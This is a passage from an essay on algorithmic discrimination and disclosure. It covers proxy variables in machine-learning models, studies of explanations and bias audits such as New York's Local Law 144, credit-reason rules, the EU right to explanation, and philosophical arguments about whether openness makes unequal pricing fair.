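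A firm can offer a simplified explanation instead, such as "frequent orders raise your price". A common way to produce one is to fit a second, simpler model to the prices set by the original model. If the simpler model reproduces 90% of the prices, one in ten customers receives an explanation that doesn't account for what they pay. Those customers might mostly belong to one ethnic group, and the firm wouldn't find out unless it checked.

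### How a model can rebuild a trait it never receives

Deleting age or race from the inputs doesn't make a learned rule easier to assess. During training, a model gives weight to whatever improves its predictions. If older customers accept a price of $14 more often, the model will give weight to anything older customers tend to buy, and may approximate a rule based on age.

Lipton and colleagues proved that this imitation can be exact when the other inputs fully determine the trait. They also simulated a case in which the inputs determine it only partly, using 2,000 invented job applicants. The men averaged 11 years of experience and the women five, and past employers had hired on experience alone. The women also tended to have longer hair, which had never affected hiring. An ordinary model trained on these records selected women at 26% of the men's rate.

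The researchers then applied a published method for equalising the two rates. It uses each applicant's sex to train the model but not to score applicants. Without sex as an input, the model could favour women only through a correlated trait, and it used hair length. Women's hiring rate rose to 105% of men's, but the model rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted some less experienced men because theirs was long. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 74%.

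Weak proxies can have similar effects. Lipton and colleagues took records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science and simulated past bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The remaining inputs, such as country and research interests, predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The equalising method then turned 43 admissions into rejections. Five of these applicants were women whose other details resembled the men's.

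These models relied on proxies because their developers wanted to equalise outcomes, whereas the grocery firm would train its model to raise revenue. But in both cases, the model uses correlated inputs because they help achieve the goal it was trained for.

The hair example also shows a limit of disclosing effects. An employer that published hiring rates for men and women would appear to treat them equally, but the totals would not show that well-qualified women with short hair were disadvantaged. Lipton and colleagues prefer setting a separate pass mark for each group, which keeps the best-qualified people in each group ahead and is easier for policymakers to understand. But this method discriminates explicitly, so it is also the hardest to defend in an American court.

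### What a buyer learns from each disclosure

Suppose a woman in group X sees a price of $14 under version B, the postcode rule. She would learn something different from each kind of disclosure.

| Disclosure | What she learns | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Of use | Her personal data affected the price | Which data, and whether $14 is the higher price |
| Of the rule | Her postcode costs her $4 | Who lives in the $14 postcodes, and whether deliveries there cost more |
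| Of effects | Group X pays $1.60 more on average | What causes the gap, and whether her own price is correct |
| Individual reasons | The firm's records show no supermarket in her postcode | Whether group X receives this reason more often |

Only the disclosure of effects states the price gap between the groups. A shopper could estimate the gap from the rule and census data, but few would do that to save $4, and nobody could do it for a model with 300 interacting inputs. The firm can report average prices by group without explaining its model.

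But it does need to know which group each customer belongs to. A grocery firm normally has no record of its customers' ethnic origin. It would have to ask them, which many would resent, or guess from names and addresses, which would introduce errors.

### Can people spot bias in an explanation?

Few of the shoppers in Dublin and Santiago remembered a price notice, and people can miss discrimination even in an explanation they have studied. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) analysed the answers of 350 American adults who each judged 20 loan applicants in two sets of ten. An AI system had predicted whether each applicant would repay on time, and the participants then gave their own view.

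Most of the data came from a real lending site, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender and university and trained the system to be biased against women. In each set of ten applicants, it predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time.

Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the university instead, which revealed the gender if it was a women's college. About three-fifths of all participants also saw a chart explaining how much each detail had counted for or against the applicant.

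After the first ten applicants, all participants learned that the system had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some of those who saw applicants' universities also received a diagram showing which universities were associated with women. The table shows the effects on how fair participants rated the system on a five-point scale and on the share of women they approved.

| Change | Gender shown | University shown |
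|---|---|---|
| Explanation added: fairness rating | Fell by 0.89 | No significant change |
| Explanation added: women approved | Fell by 13 percentage points | Fell by 7 points |
| Bias then disclosed: fairness rating | No significant change | Fell by 0.43 |
| Bias then disclosed: women approved | Rose by 8 points | Rose by 7 points |
| Bias and college link disclosed: fairness rating | Not tested | Fell by 0.66 |
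| Bias and college link disclosed: women approved | Not tested | Rose by 10 points |

*The last four rows cover participants who also had explanations.*

Explanations helped people detect direct bias but not bias through a proxy. A reader needs no further information to see a problem when a chart shows "gender" counting against an applicant, but when it shows her university counting against her, the reader has to know that it is a women's college and suspect that this is the reason. Many participants instead took the chart as information about the college. One wrote that an applicant "didn't go to a good college". Another thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but did not know how to find it in the charts.

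The explanations also made decisions less fair, even among people who had noticed the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a chart may help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of challenging it. After the researchers disclosed the bias, participants with explanations approved more women. But they still treated men and women no more equally than people who had received neither explanations nor disclosures.

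The participants were not professional lenders, and the bias was artificial. But in some ways their task was easier than a customer's would be. University was the only strong proxy in the data, and the system was simple enough for the chart to show exactly how much each displayed detail counted. The system also used some details that participants did not see. A customer of the grocery firm, whose model has 300 inputs, would have neither advantage. She would probably need someone else to measure the gap and identify the proxies.

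### What experts can test

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that experts can determine whom an algorithm disadvantages more easily than whom a human decision-maker disadvantages. A manager who rejects an applicant may lie about her reasons or not know them. An algorithm has no hidden motives, and its developers can keep a complete record of how they built it.

Their argument depends on a distinction between two programs. The "screener" scores people, while the "trainer" produces the screener from past data. An investigator who can examine both could ask more specific questions about the grocery firm's model than anyone could ask a manager:

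- Did the sales records used for training come from a period when some neighbourhoods never received discounts?
- Did the firm train the model to recover delivery costs or to maximise revenue?
- If the investigator removes postcode and trains the model again, how much of the gap between the groups remains?
- If two customers differ only in their postcodes, what does each pay?

To find discrimination through proxies, she has to compare the prices that different groups pay. Changing a customer's recorded ethnic origin in version B wouldn't reveal it, because the rule doesn't use ethnic origin and the price would stay the same. The firm could truthfully report that result while group X went on paying more.

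The investigator also has to decide which customers to compare. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring "unjustified" disparities, such as when a hiring process favours one group over similarly qualified members of another. For version B, this could mean comparing customers who cost the same to serve. If she instead compared only customers in the same postcode, she would be adjusting for the factor that causes the gap, and the gap would disappear because neighbours all pay the same price.

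All this requires access to the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make firms store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make it available for examination and experiments. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. The Workday plaintiffs face roughly this problem, because Workday has tested its software for bias but does not have to show them the results.

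Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) had good access to another hiring company, pymetrics, whose models score applicants on how they play online games. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, they obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from the company, under an agreement that did not allow it to edit or veto the research.

Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, well above the four-fifths guideline, and researchers from pymetrics had previously reported similar results. But US guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job. When Bommasani and colleagues did so, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data.

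An average across jobs can hide a disparity in one job when another job offsets it. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The model recommends 30 Black and 60 white applicants for the first job, and 90 Black and 80 white applicants for the second. The ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white rate is 0.5 for the first job, but across both jobs the rates are 60% and 70%, a ratio of 0.86.

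The pymetrics games measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed and do not overtly involve race. The company also tries to remove bias from each model. An applicant who knew this would have had no reason to expect a racial gap. The figures do not prove unlawful discrimination, because the researchers did not test whether the games predict job performance, and only 40% of applicants had reported their race.

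The researchers also ran all the applicants through every model, which nobody could do with human recruiters. They found that every applicant would have been recommended for at least one position. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that algorithms allow unusually thorough tests. But the study was possible only because pymetrics agreed to share its data.

### New York City's compulsory audits

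New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless each tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

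The law therefore requires disclosure of both the tool's use and its effects. An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects or gives high scores to people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, so it would not have had to measure the gap that Mobley alleges for older applicants.

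*Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of 16 people who work with these audits, notes that the law sets no maximum disparity. Under this law, an employer that finds a large disparity may keep using the tool once it has published the result. Lawmakers expected publicity and applicants' choices to push employers towards fairer tools.

Applicants would have to find the audits to learn whom an AI system disadvantages. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for information from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checks and a survey of the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. None of the reports explained the results well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

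The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's, so two employers using the same software can reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell a violation from a lawful decision not to publish.

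The published results may be a poor guide to the tools in use. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but in the interviews for *Auditing Work*, auditors estimated that many tools, if not most, fall below that level. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report with two ratios below 0.8 from its website before the students began their search, though it may simply have stopped using the tool.

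Employers have a reason to withhold bad results. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation, but a published disparity could help rejected applicants bring a much more expensive lawsuit.

Even an honest audit can miss discrimination if it looks only at totals. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected and analysed the audits published under the law. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites a 2025 review of 116 of these audits, which called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias". The paper also shows what such audits could overlook at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency.

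Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But an analysis of each stage found five disparities. For example, women's rate of being shortlisted for full-time jobs was 76% of men's, and there were pay gaps within 15 of 20 sectors. *Applied and Filtered* concludes that audits limited to the overall figures, like those in New York, would have found no discrimination.

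The city has also enforced the law weakly. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The city relied on complaints to discover violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

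New York's experience is weak evidence against Kleinberg and colleagues, because the city never required the access they consider essential. The auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* had great difficulty getting data from employers and software companies. Employers may also pool their data with data from other employers that use the same software, so a published ratio may not describe any one employer's applicants. New York's experience does undermine the hope that publishing a few ratios will reveal discrimination when employers decide whether the law covers them and nobody checks.

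### Reasons for a refused loan

American credit law instead entitles each rejected applicant to individual reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear to her, so the lender cannot substitute more plausible ones.

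But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently. The commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. This advice is sensible for a simple scorecard, but four factors may account for only a small part of a decision based on hundreds of inputs.

If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to know which company supplied it, obtain a free copy and dispute any errors. An applicant refused for "delinquent accounts" may discover that the accounts belong to someone else with the same name. If the reason is accurate, she can at least learn what to improve before applying again.

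Regulation B requires less disclosure about price. A borrower who accepts a lender's counteroffer has no right to reasons under this rule, even if she applied for a loan at 6% and the counteroffer was 8%. She may receive a separate notice if the lender based the higher rate on her credit report.

### The EU's right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

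The Court held that she could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

An explanation of this kind could be more useful than an American notice that lists only "length of residence", because "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for two years" gives her the direction and size of the effect. She can correct wrong data, and the regulation also entitles her to have a person review the decision, give her own view and contest the outcome.

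The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as an excuse for withholding information. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. At least one outsider with legal powers can therefore inspect the system, but the inspection is meant to settle one person's request, not to compare groups.

The right applies only to automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a phone contract qualified in this case, but a $4 difference in the price of a grocery subscription might not.

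### Why individual reasons cannot reveal a group pattern

Suppose 500 people from group X and 500 from group Y apply for a loan, and the lender refuses everyone with a short credit history. It refuses 200 people in group X and 50 in group Y. All 250 receive the same accurate letter, which gives "length of credit history" as the reason.

The lender has approved 60% of group X and 90% of group Y, a ratio of 0.67, but no applicant could calculate this from her letter. Even if all 200 refused applicants from group X compared letters, they would not know whether the lender had refused 200 out of 500 or out of 5,000. They would need to know how many people from the group it had approved, and those people received no letter.

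An EU explanation would have the same limitation. Even if the lender told each person exactly how many more years of credit history she needed, she would not learn that people in her group were four times as likely to be refused. She could contest her result, but if her data were correct and the lender had applied its rule consistently, she would find no mistake to complain about.

Lenders themselves may not know which groups their systems disadvantage. Regulation B generally prohibits them from asking applicants about race or sex, to make explicit discrimination harder. For mortgages, however, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many lenders to report each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex along with the decision, and the government publishes much of the data. Researchers can therefore compare a lender's approval rates across groups without its cooperation. But the public data leave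 out credit scores, so researchers who find a gap may be unable to tell how much of it the lender could justify.

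## Can openness make unequal treatment fair?

If researchers had every credit score, they could tell how much of a gap a lender's criteria explain. Whether the lender should use those criteria is a moral question. A lender that publishes its whole rule may think it has settled that question too, since its borrowers know how they will be judged. The best arguments for this view come largely from philosophers who were writing about toxic waste, voting and war.

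### Honesty and consent

The simplest argument for disclosure is that it ends a deception. A hidden rule wrongs customers because they reasonably believe that everybody pays the same. A clear notice corrects that belief, so the price becomes fair if nothing else was wrong with it. But the price may well be unfair for another reason. In version A of the grocery subscription, a woman of 70 still pays $14 instead of $10 because of her age after the firm prints the rule. Many shoppers also won't read or understand the notice, so they will go on believing that everybody pays the same.

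A bolder argument adds that the customer consented. This requires assuming that the customer understands the rule and is free to refuse, and that a competent adult who accepts those terms can't complain about the result. The last assumption is the legal maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, roughly "a willing person suffers no wrong". On this view, if the woman knew that her younger neighbour pays $10, she gave up her objection when she paid $14.

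The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubts that consent works like this. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), he imagines someone in a hurry who clicks "Agree" on a software update without reading the terms, then wonders whether they included giving Bill Gates half of all future income. On what Scanlon calls the will-based view, this person has not agreed to that, because they neither knew about it nor intended it.

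Scanlon thinks that explanation is wrong, because people can lose a claim without deciding to. In his example, a gym that is closing tells its members that it will give away anything left in their lockers after a certain date. One member reads the notice and means to collect his shoes, but forgets. The gym may dispose of them even though he never chose to give them up, because he had the choice to collect them. Similarly, a climber who signs a waiver without reading it can lose his right to complain if he should reasonably have understood what he was signing. But a user who accepts a software update without reading its terms would not be bound by a clause promising a gift to Bill Gates, because nobody should have to expect such a clause there.

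If Scanlon is right, a firm doesn't have to prove that each customer read its notice, but it does have to put people in a position where they should have understood it. A label that leaves them unsure whether $14 is the high price or the low one hardly does that.

Consenting to a price is also different from consenting to the reason for it. A stranded driver who pays $500 for a $100 tow agrees to the price because the alternative is a night on the roadside. He doesn't agree that the tow company was right to charge him more for being stranded. Likewise, the 70-year-old woman agrees only that the deliveries are worth at least $14 to her. She can refuse the subscription, but she can't change her age. If she reads the rule and refuses, and no other shop delivers, she goes without deliveries because of a rule she never consented to.

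### Fair warning

Scanlon's own theory is a better defence of openness than consent is. The theory, set out in *The Significance of Choice* (1988), starts from the claim that people have good reason to want what happens to them to depend on what they choose. A diner who orders for herself is more likely to get a meal she likes. She may also want her choice to express her taste, or to show that she is competent to choose. People also want the chance to avoid outcomes that are simply bad.

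In Scanlon's main example, town officials have to dig up hazardous waste near some houses and move it to a safer place. They fence both sites, wet the material, cover the trucks and warn people to stay indoors. Some of the chemical escapes anyway, and a few unusually sensitive people suffer lung damage. One man never heard the warnings and went for his usual walk. A woman heard them but was curious, so she sneaked past the guards and climbed the fence. Another man heard the warnings, forgot about them and was exercising in his yard when the trucks went by.

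Scanlon argues that the officials had done enough for both the woman who climbed the fence and the man who forgot, because they gave both a good opportunity to stay safe, along with the fences and other precautions. He rejects what he calls the Forfeiture View, that the woman lost her right to complain when she decided to climb. The man who forgot never decided to take a risk, and he has no more of a complaint than she does. The man who heard nothing didn't have the same opportunity to stay safe. The town may have done all it reasonably could for him too, but it left him in a worse position than the others.

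Applied to prices, the argument would be that a firm has done enough if it clearly announces a surcharge and gives people an easy way to avoid it. Most of us think about library fines roughly this way. Version A is very different from a library fine. Residents could avoid the chemical by staying indoors for a day, but no customer can leave her age group. The town also had to move the waste, which would otherwise have seeped into the water supply, whereas the grocery firm could charge everyone the same. The officials gained nothing when someone breathed the chemical, but the firm gains $4 a month from every customer who fails to avoid the surcharge, so it has a reason to make avoiding it difficult.

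Scanlon argues that even a fully voluntary choice doesn't always show that others did enough for the person who made it. In discussing poverty, he says that offering people an opportunity does little for them if their circumstances make them very unlikely to take it. Similarly, a notice does little for a housebound customer with only one delivery service in town, because that customer is very unlikely to refuse the service.

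Voorhoeve (2007), in *Scanlon on substantive responsibility*, discusses the common judgment that preventing harms people can't avoid should take priority over preventing harms they can. By that ranking, a $4 surcharge based on age is worse than a $4 surcharge on weekly orders, even if the firm announces both. Warnings don't prevent every avoidable harm. In Voorhoeve's variation on the waste example, officials can warn everyone, but they can predict that the warning will make one person curious enough to visit the site, and they can't know in advance who she is.

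Scanlon accepts that moral argument has to rely on rough, typical estimates of what a choice is worth, because nobody knows what it is worth to each individual. But a firm that personalises its prices may know this, because a pricing model can predict which customers are unable or unlikely to go elsewhere. If the firm charges those customers more, it cannot defend the price by saying that most people could have avoided it.

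### Rules that have to face criticism

Openness might also lead to better rules. A manager who has to publish a pricing rule needs an argument for it, and she may drop the rule if she can't find one. John Stuart Mill used this reasoning in 1861 to defend open voting, claiming that "the bare fact of having to give an account of their conduct" pushes people towards conduct they can defend (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity*, 2005). The American lawyer Louis Brandeis made the same point with the line "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants" (quoted in Novak, 2025).

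Unlike the arguments from consent and fair warning, this argument holds even when most customers ignore the notice, because a few journalists or campaigners can criticise the treatment. It also applies to people who can't change the trait in question. For example, a pensioner who is charged more because of her age can campaign against the surcharge.

The argument works only if the audience objects and the firm cares. A company with no competitors can withstand a lot of criticism. Some audiences also share the prejudice. Feryn, a garage-door company, assumed its customers did when its director openly blamed them for its refusal to hire immigrants. Justice Ginsburg placed a similar hope in openness when she defended candid admissions preferences, but she was comparing policies she already considered lawful.

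People can also respond to scrutiny by changing how they explain their actions. The political theorist Jon Elster argues that politicians have to present selfish aims as impartial ones in public, and that some of them may come to believe what they say. He calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". The evidence is mixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to their own interests more in public than in private. The grocery firm would probably find a polite and accurate description for version C, such as "a welcome-back offer for returning customers", but weekly shoppers would still pay $14.

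### Kant's test and the powerful

Immanuel Kant went further than Mill and made publicity a test of justice. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. One of his examples is a large state that wants to annex a smaller state because the smaller one divides its territory. If the large state announced this policy, small states would unite against it or rival powers would compete for the same territory. Kant took the policy's need for secrecy as a sign that it is unjust.

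Kant also warned that being able to publish a maxim doesn't make it just, because people with decidedly superior power have no need to hide their plans. In his example, if nobody can resist a ruler, he can announce that he will put the ringleaders of every rebellion to death, and the announcement won't weaken him.

The same thing happens with version A. In a town with five delivery services, the firm can't announce that people over 60 pay more without losing those customers. In a town where it is the only service, it can announce the rule and keep them, because they have no alternative. Kant's test therefore rules out the surcharge only where older customers could have avoided it by switching services.

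It can also rule out rules that aren't unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police raid on the mafia, which would fail if the police announced the date. Version C has a milder form of this problem. Once weekly shoppers learn that a month's break brings the price down to $10, some will take a break just for the discount, and the firm will be giving discounts to customers it would have kept anyway. Being easy to exploit in this way doesn't make version C unfair.

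The philosopher David Luban has suggested qualifying the publicity test. If publicity would defeat a policy, that is evidence of injustice only when the people who defeat it have morally justifiable grounds. Older customers who leave because they resent a surcharge based on age have such grounds, but weekly shoppers who only want a discount don't. This seems right, but it means we have to judge whether the objections are justified without relying on the test.

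The result also depends on how the firm words its maxim. A firm that announced "Charge people over 60 more because they rarely compare prices" would cause an outcry, but if its annual report described the same policy as "Charge what each part of the market will bear", no one would notice.

Kant also offered a positive principle, that maxims which need publicity to succeed are consistent with both justice and good politics. Open discrimination looks like a counterexample, because a "whites only" sign is unjust but must be public to keep people out.

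Not everyone accepts even the negative half of Kant's view. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought some actions are right only if they stay secret, because others would copy them with worse results. A shop that quietly gives its poorest customers a lower price might defend itself this way if announcing the discount would embarrass them or attract false claims. In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for public acknowledgement, against criticism from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer.

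### What Rawls adds

Philosophers now associate that requirement mainly with John Rawls, the American author of *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls thought that citizens should know the rules of their shared institutions as well as if they had agreed on them together, and should know that everyone else knows them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides his condition into three requirements:

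- The principles must not depend on anyone's being ignorant of them.
- People must be able to find out what the principles demand of them.
- Others must be able to check whether people comply.

Neither Kant nor Rawls thought that publishing an unjust rule makes it just. Kant looked for policies that would fail if they became public. In choosing between principles of justice, Rawls treated publicity as one of several qualities that good principles need. He wanted institutions to be just and everyone to recognise that they are.

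Rawls applied the condition to the basic principles of a society, so using it for grocery prices is only an analogy, but it still sets a useful standard. A notice that "an algorithm" used "your personal data" fails it, because customers can't find out what the rule is. A model with 300 interacting inputs would fail even if the firm published all of them. Version A, the crudest and most openly discriminatory of these rules, would pass easily, because anyone can understand it and two customers of different ages can check it by comparing bills.

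G. A. Cohen, a critic of Rawls, denied that justice has to be checkable. If a husband refuses to wash up because his back hurts, his wife may be unable to tell whether he is doing his fair share, but it is still unfair if he isn't. By the same reasoning, a complicated pricing model could treat everyone fairly without anyone being able to confirm it. Defenders of Rawls reply that good faith is enough only when people give up little compared with the benefits, and that people who make large sacrifices deserve some assurance that others are doing their part.

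### What is wrong with charging older people more?

If openness alone doesn't make a rule fair, its effect depends on what was wrong with the rule. Philosophers disagree about what that is, and version A illustrates their disagreement.

Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, argues in *When is Discrimination Wrong?* that it is wrong to distinguish between people on the basis of a trait when doing so demeans any of them. She rejects the more familiar explanations that discrimination is wrong because the discriminator is prejudiced, relies on stereotypes or ignores merit. Moreau explains in *Faces of Inequality* that, for Hellman, an act demeans someone only if it expresses that they are worth less than others and the person doing it has the power to put them down. For example, an employee who spits at her boss insults him but usually lacks the power to lower his status.

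On this account, version A is wrong only if the surcharge demeans older people, which depends partly on the reason the firm gives. Few people would be offended if the firm said that over-60s pay $14 because their deliveries take longer. But if it said they pay more because they seldom notice a price rise, it would be treating them as easy to fool. Announcing a demeaning rule doesn't stop it from being demeaning, and will make more people aware of the insult.

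Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) traces the wrong of discrimination to a failure to respect people as persons, whose interests matter and who run their own lives. Moreau (2020), in *Discrimination, Subordination and Deliberative Freedom*, reads him as holding that respecting someone's autonomy involves both respecting the choices she has made and giving her the conditions to make more. If the firm hides version A, it does neither. It ignores that this woman compares prices every week, and it keeps her from considering the rule when she decides what to buy. If the firm announces the rule, she can take it into account, but the firm still prices her as a typical 70-year-old, regardless of the choices she has made.

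Sophia Moreau, a legal philosopher, thinks discrimination can be wrong in at least three ways, all of which fail to treat people as equals. It can keep a social group in a lower position. It can leave people without a basic good, something they need to take part in their society as equals. And it can deny them a "deliberative freedom" by making a trait such as their sex weigh on their decisions when they have a right to decide without that burden.

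Announcing version A could increase the burden on deliberation. A customer who doesn't know about the rule loses $4 a month but never thinks about her age when she buys food. Once she knows, every bill may remind her of her age. Lippert-Rasmussen objects to this part of Moreau's theory. He argues that if a woman would earn less than a man in every job open to her, that is unfair but can't affect her deliberation, because it gives her no reason to choose one job over another. Moreau replies that a cost a woman faces everywhere stops her from forgetting her sex. If every grocer charged older people more, Moreau's reply would apply to age too.

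Lippert-Rasmussen holds that discrimination, when it is wrong, is wrong because of the harm it does, and he gives extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. On this view, an announcement should be judged by how much harm it prevents or causes. Suppose 100 older customers each pay $4 a month too much. If 20 of them read the notice and switch to the same service for $10, the total overcharge falls from $400 a month to $320. But the other 80 are no better off, and some may be worse off because they now feel insulted or cheated. If nobody can switch, the announcement may only upset people.

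### When the announcement is an insult

The insult is clearest when a rule excludes people by race. Two restaurants might refuse to serve the same ethnic group. One posts the rule on its door, while staff at the other tell members of the group that every table is taken.

Everyone in the group who walks past the sign learns that the owner considers them unfit to eat there, including people who never wanted to. Other passers-by learn it too, and some will take it as permission to exclude the group too. For Hellman, the sign demeans people in a way that a quiet refusal doesn't, at least until someone finds out about the refusal. Moreau would add that the sign's effect depends on how society treats the group. In *Faces of Inequality*, she argues that even an employee can lower a boss's social standing by spitting at them, if the employee is white and the boss is Black, because of the history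 between the groups.

The restaurant without a sign doesn't necessarily treat people better. Its victims waste their evening, and they can't warn their friends, organise a protest or sue. They may not be sure that they were discriminated against, and may start to wonder about every other restaurant that says it is full. Scanlon sees moral criticism as a demand for justification, and gives the example "Why do you think you can treat me this way?" People who don't know how the owner has treated them can't ask that question, so the owner never has to answer it.

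How much the sign helps its victims depends on whether anyone will act on their complaint. Where courts enforce a law against discrimination, the sign is evidence against the owner. In the American South under the Jim Crow segregation laws, everybody knew the rules, and the signs helped to enforce them. Kant's warning applied there because the people who put up the signs had little to fear from publicity.

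A firm can sometimes inform people without insulting them in public. It could explain version A to each older customer in a private message instead of printing "Over-60s pay more" on its advertisements. But younger customers wouldn't see the message, so fewer of them would leave in protest.

### Why the postcode rule divides the accounts

The four accounts differ most on version B, which charges $14 in postcodes without a supermarket, so group X pays $12.40 on average and group Y pays $10.80. Suppose the firm has no good reason for the price difference, such as higher delivery costs.

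A rule about supermarkets doesn't obviously demean anyone. For cases like this, Hellman has suggested a different explanation: indirect discrimination is wrong because it compounds past injustice. Perhaps landlords and lenders once kept group X out of the neighbourhoods where supermarkets later opened. The firm didn't exclude them, but it now charges them more because of that exclusion. Printing the rule beside the price doesn't lessen this wrong.

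Moreau thinks that indirect discrimination is often just as wrong as direct discrimination, and for the same reasons, even though many of the policies "do not send any demeaning messages at all". She uses the term "structural accommodations" for practices that suit the needs of a more privileged group. Some universities hold meetings from four to six in the afternoon, a habit from the days when professors were nearly all men who didn't have to worry about childcare. Canada's Mounted Police used to require a Stetson hat, which excluded Sikhs who wear turbans. Such rules are hard to notice and remove because they seem to suit everyone.

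If Moreau is right, publishing the two averages does more to expose the wrong than publishing the neutral-sounding rule, but neither disclosure lowers anyone's bill until the firm changes the rule.

On an account based on respect, a lot depends on what the firm knew. Its managers may never have thought about who lives in which postcode, which could be innocent or could be negligence that shows how little they cared about group X. Once they have published the averages, they can't claim they didn't know. If they then keep the rule without a good reason, the disclosure makes their conduct look worse, because they are now knowingly disadvantaging group X.

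The harm account has a different difficulty. Two neighbours, one from each group, live in the same postcode and each pay $14. If they are equally well off, each suffers the same $4 harm, and an announcement that helps one find a cheaper service helps the other just as much. Harm alone does not easily explain why the neighbour from group X has a special complaint. Moreau can point to group X's lower social position, and Hellman to its history. Someone who cares only about harm might answer that the neighbours' complaints are equal, and that the gap between the groups matters because it shows where the harm is concentrated, perhaps among people who were already badly off.

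Hellman and Moreau also disagree about basic goods. Hellman (2020) praises the pluralism of Moreau's book but, as Moreau reports, suspects that leaving people without a basic good is discrimination only because it demeans them. Moreau replies that the lack of clean water on some Indigenous reserves in Canada prevents Indigenous women from fulfilling their traditional role as keepers of the water, whatever message the government's neglect may send.

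If $14 puts fresh food out of reach for people with no supermarket, Moreau could say that they lack a basic good, and the firm's wording would make no difference. Hellman would care what their situation expresses about them, and a firm that published the averages and showed no concern could express contempt that nobody had seen in the postcode rule itself. But Sangiovanni argues in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination* that Moreau overstates how far her view is from accounts like Hellman's, and that deliberative freedom isn't a separate ground for objecting to discrimination.

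### Charging regular customers more

Openness makes the most difference in version C, which charges weekly shoppers $14 and people who haven't ordered for a month $10. Weekly shoppers aren't a group that society looks down on, so the rule neither demeans them nor keeps them in a lower position. The price also depends on something each customer has done. If the firm hides the rule, it takes advantage of a habit that a customer might change if she knew what it cost her, which is a good reason to call the secret version disrespectful. Once the firm announces the rule, she can decide whether a weekly delivery is worth the extra $4. For a customer who can easily go a month without ordering, disclosure removes most of the wrong and most of the harm.

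Some customers can't take a month off. Suppose that 70% of the firm's disabled customers order every week, compared with 30% of the others. Disabled customers then pay $12.80 on average and the others pay $11.20, the same $1.60 gap as in version B. Announcing version C helps a disabled customer who depends on the deliveries about as much as announcing version A helps a woman of 70. Both learn why they pay more, but they still pay the higher price.
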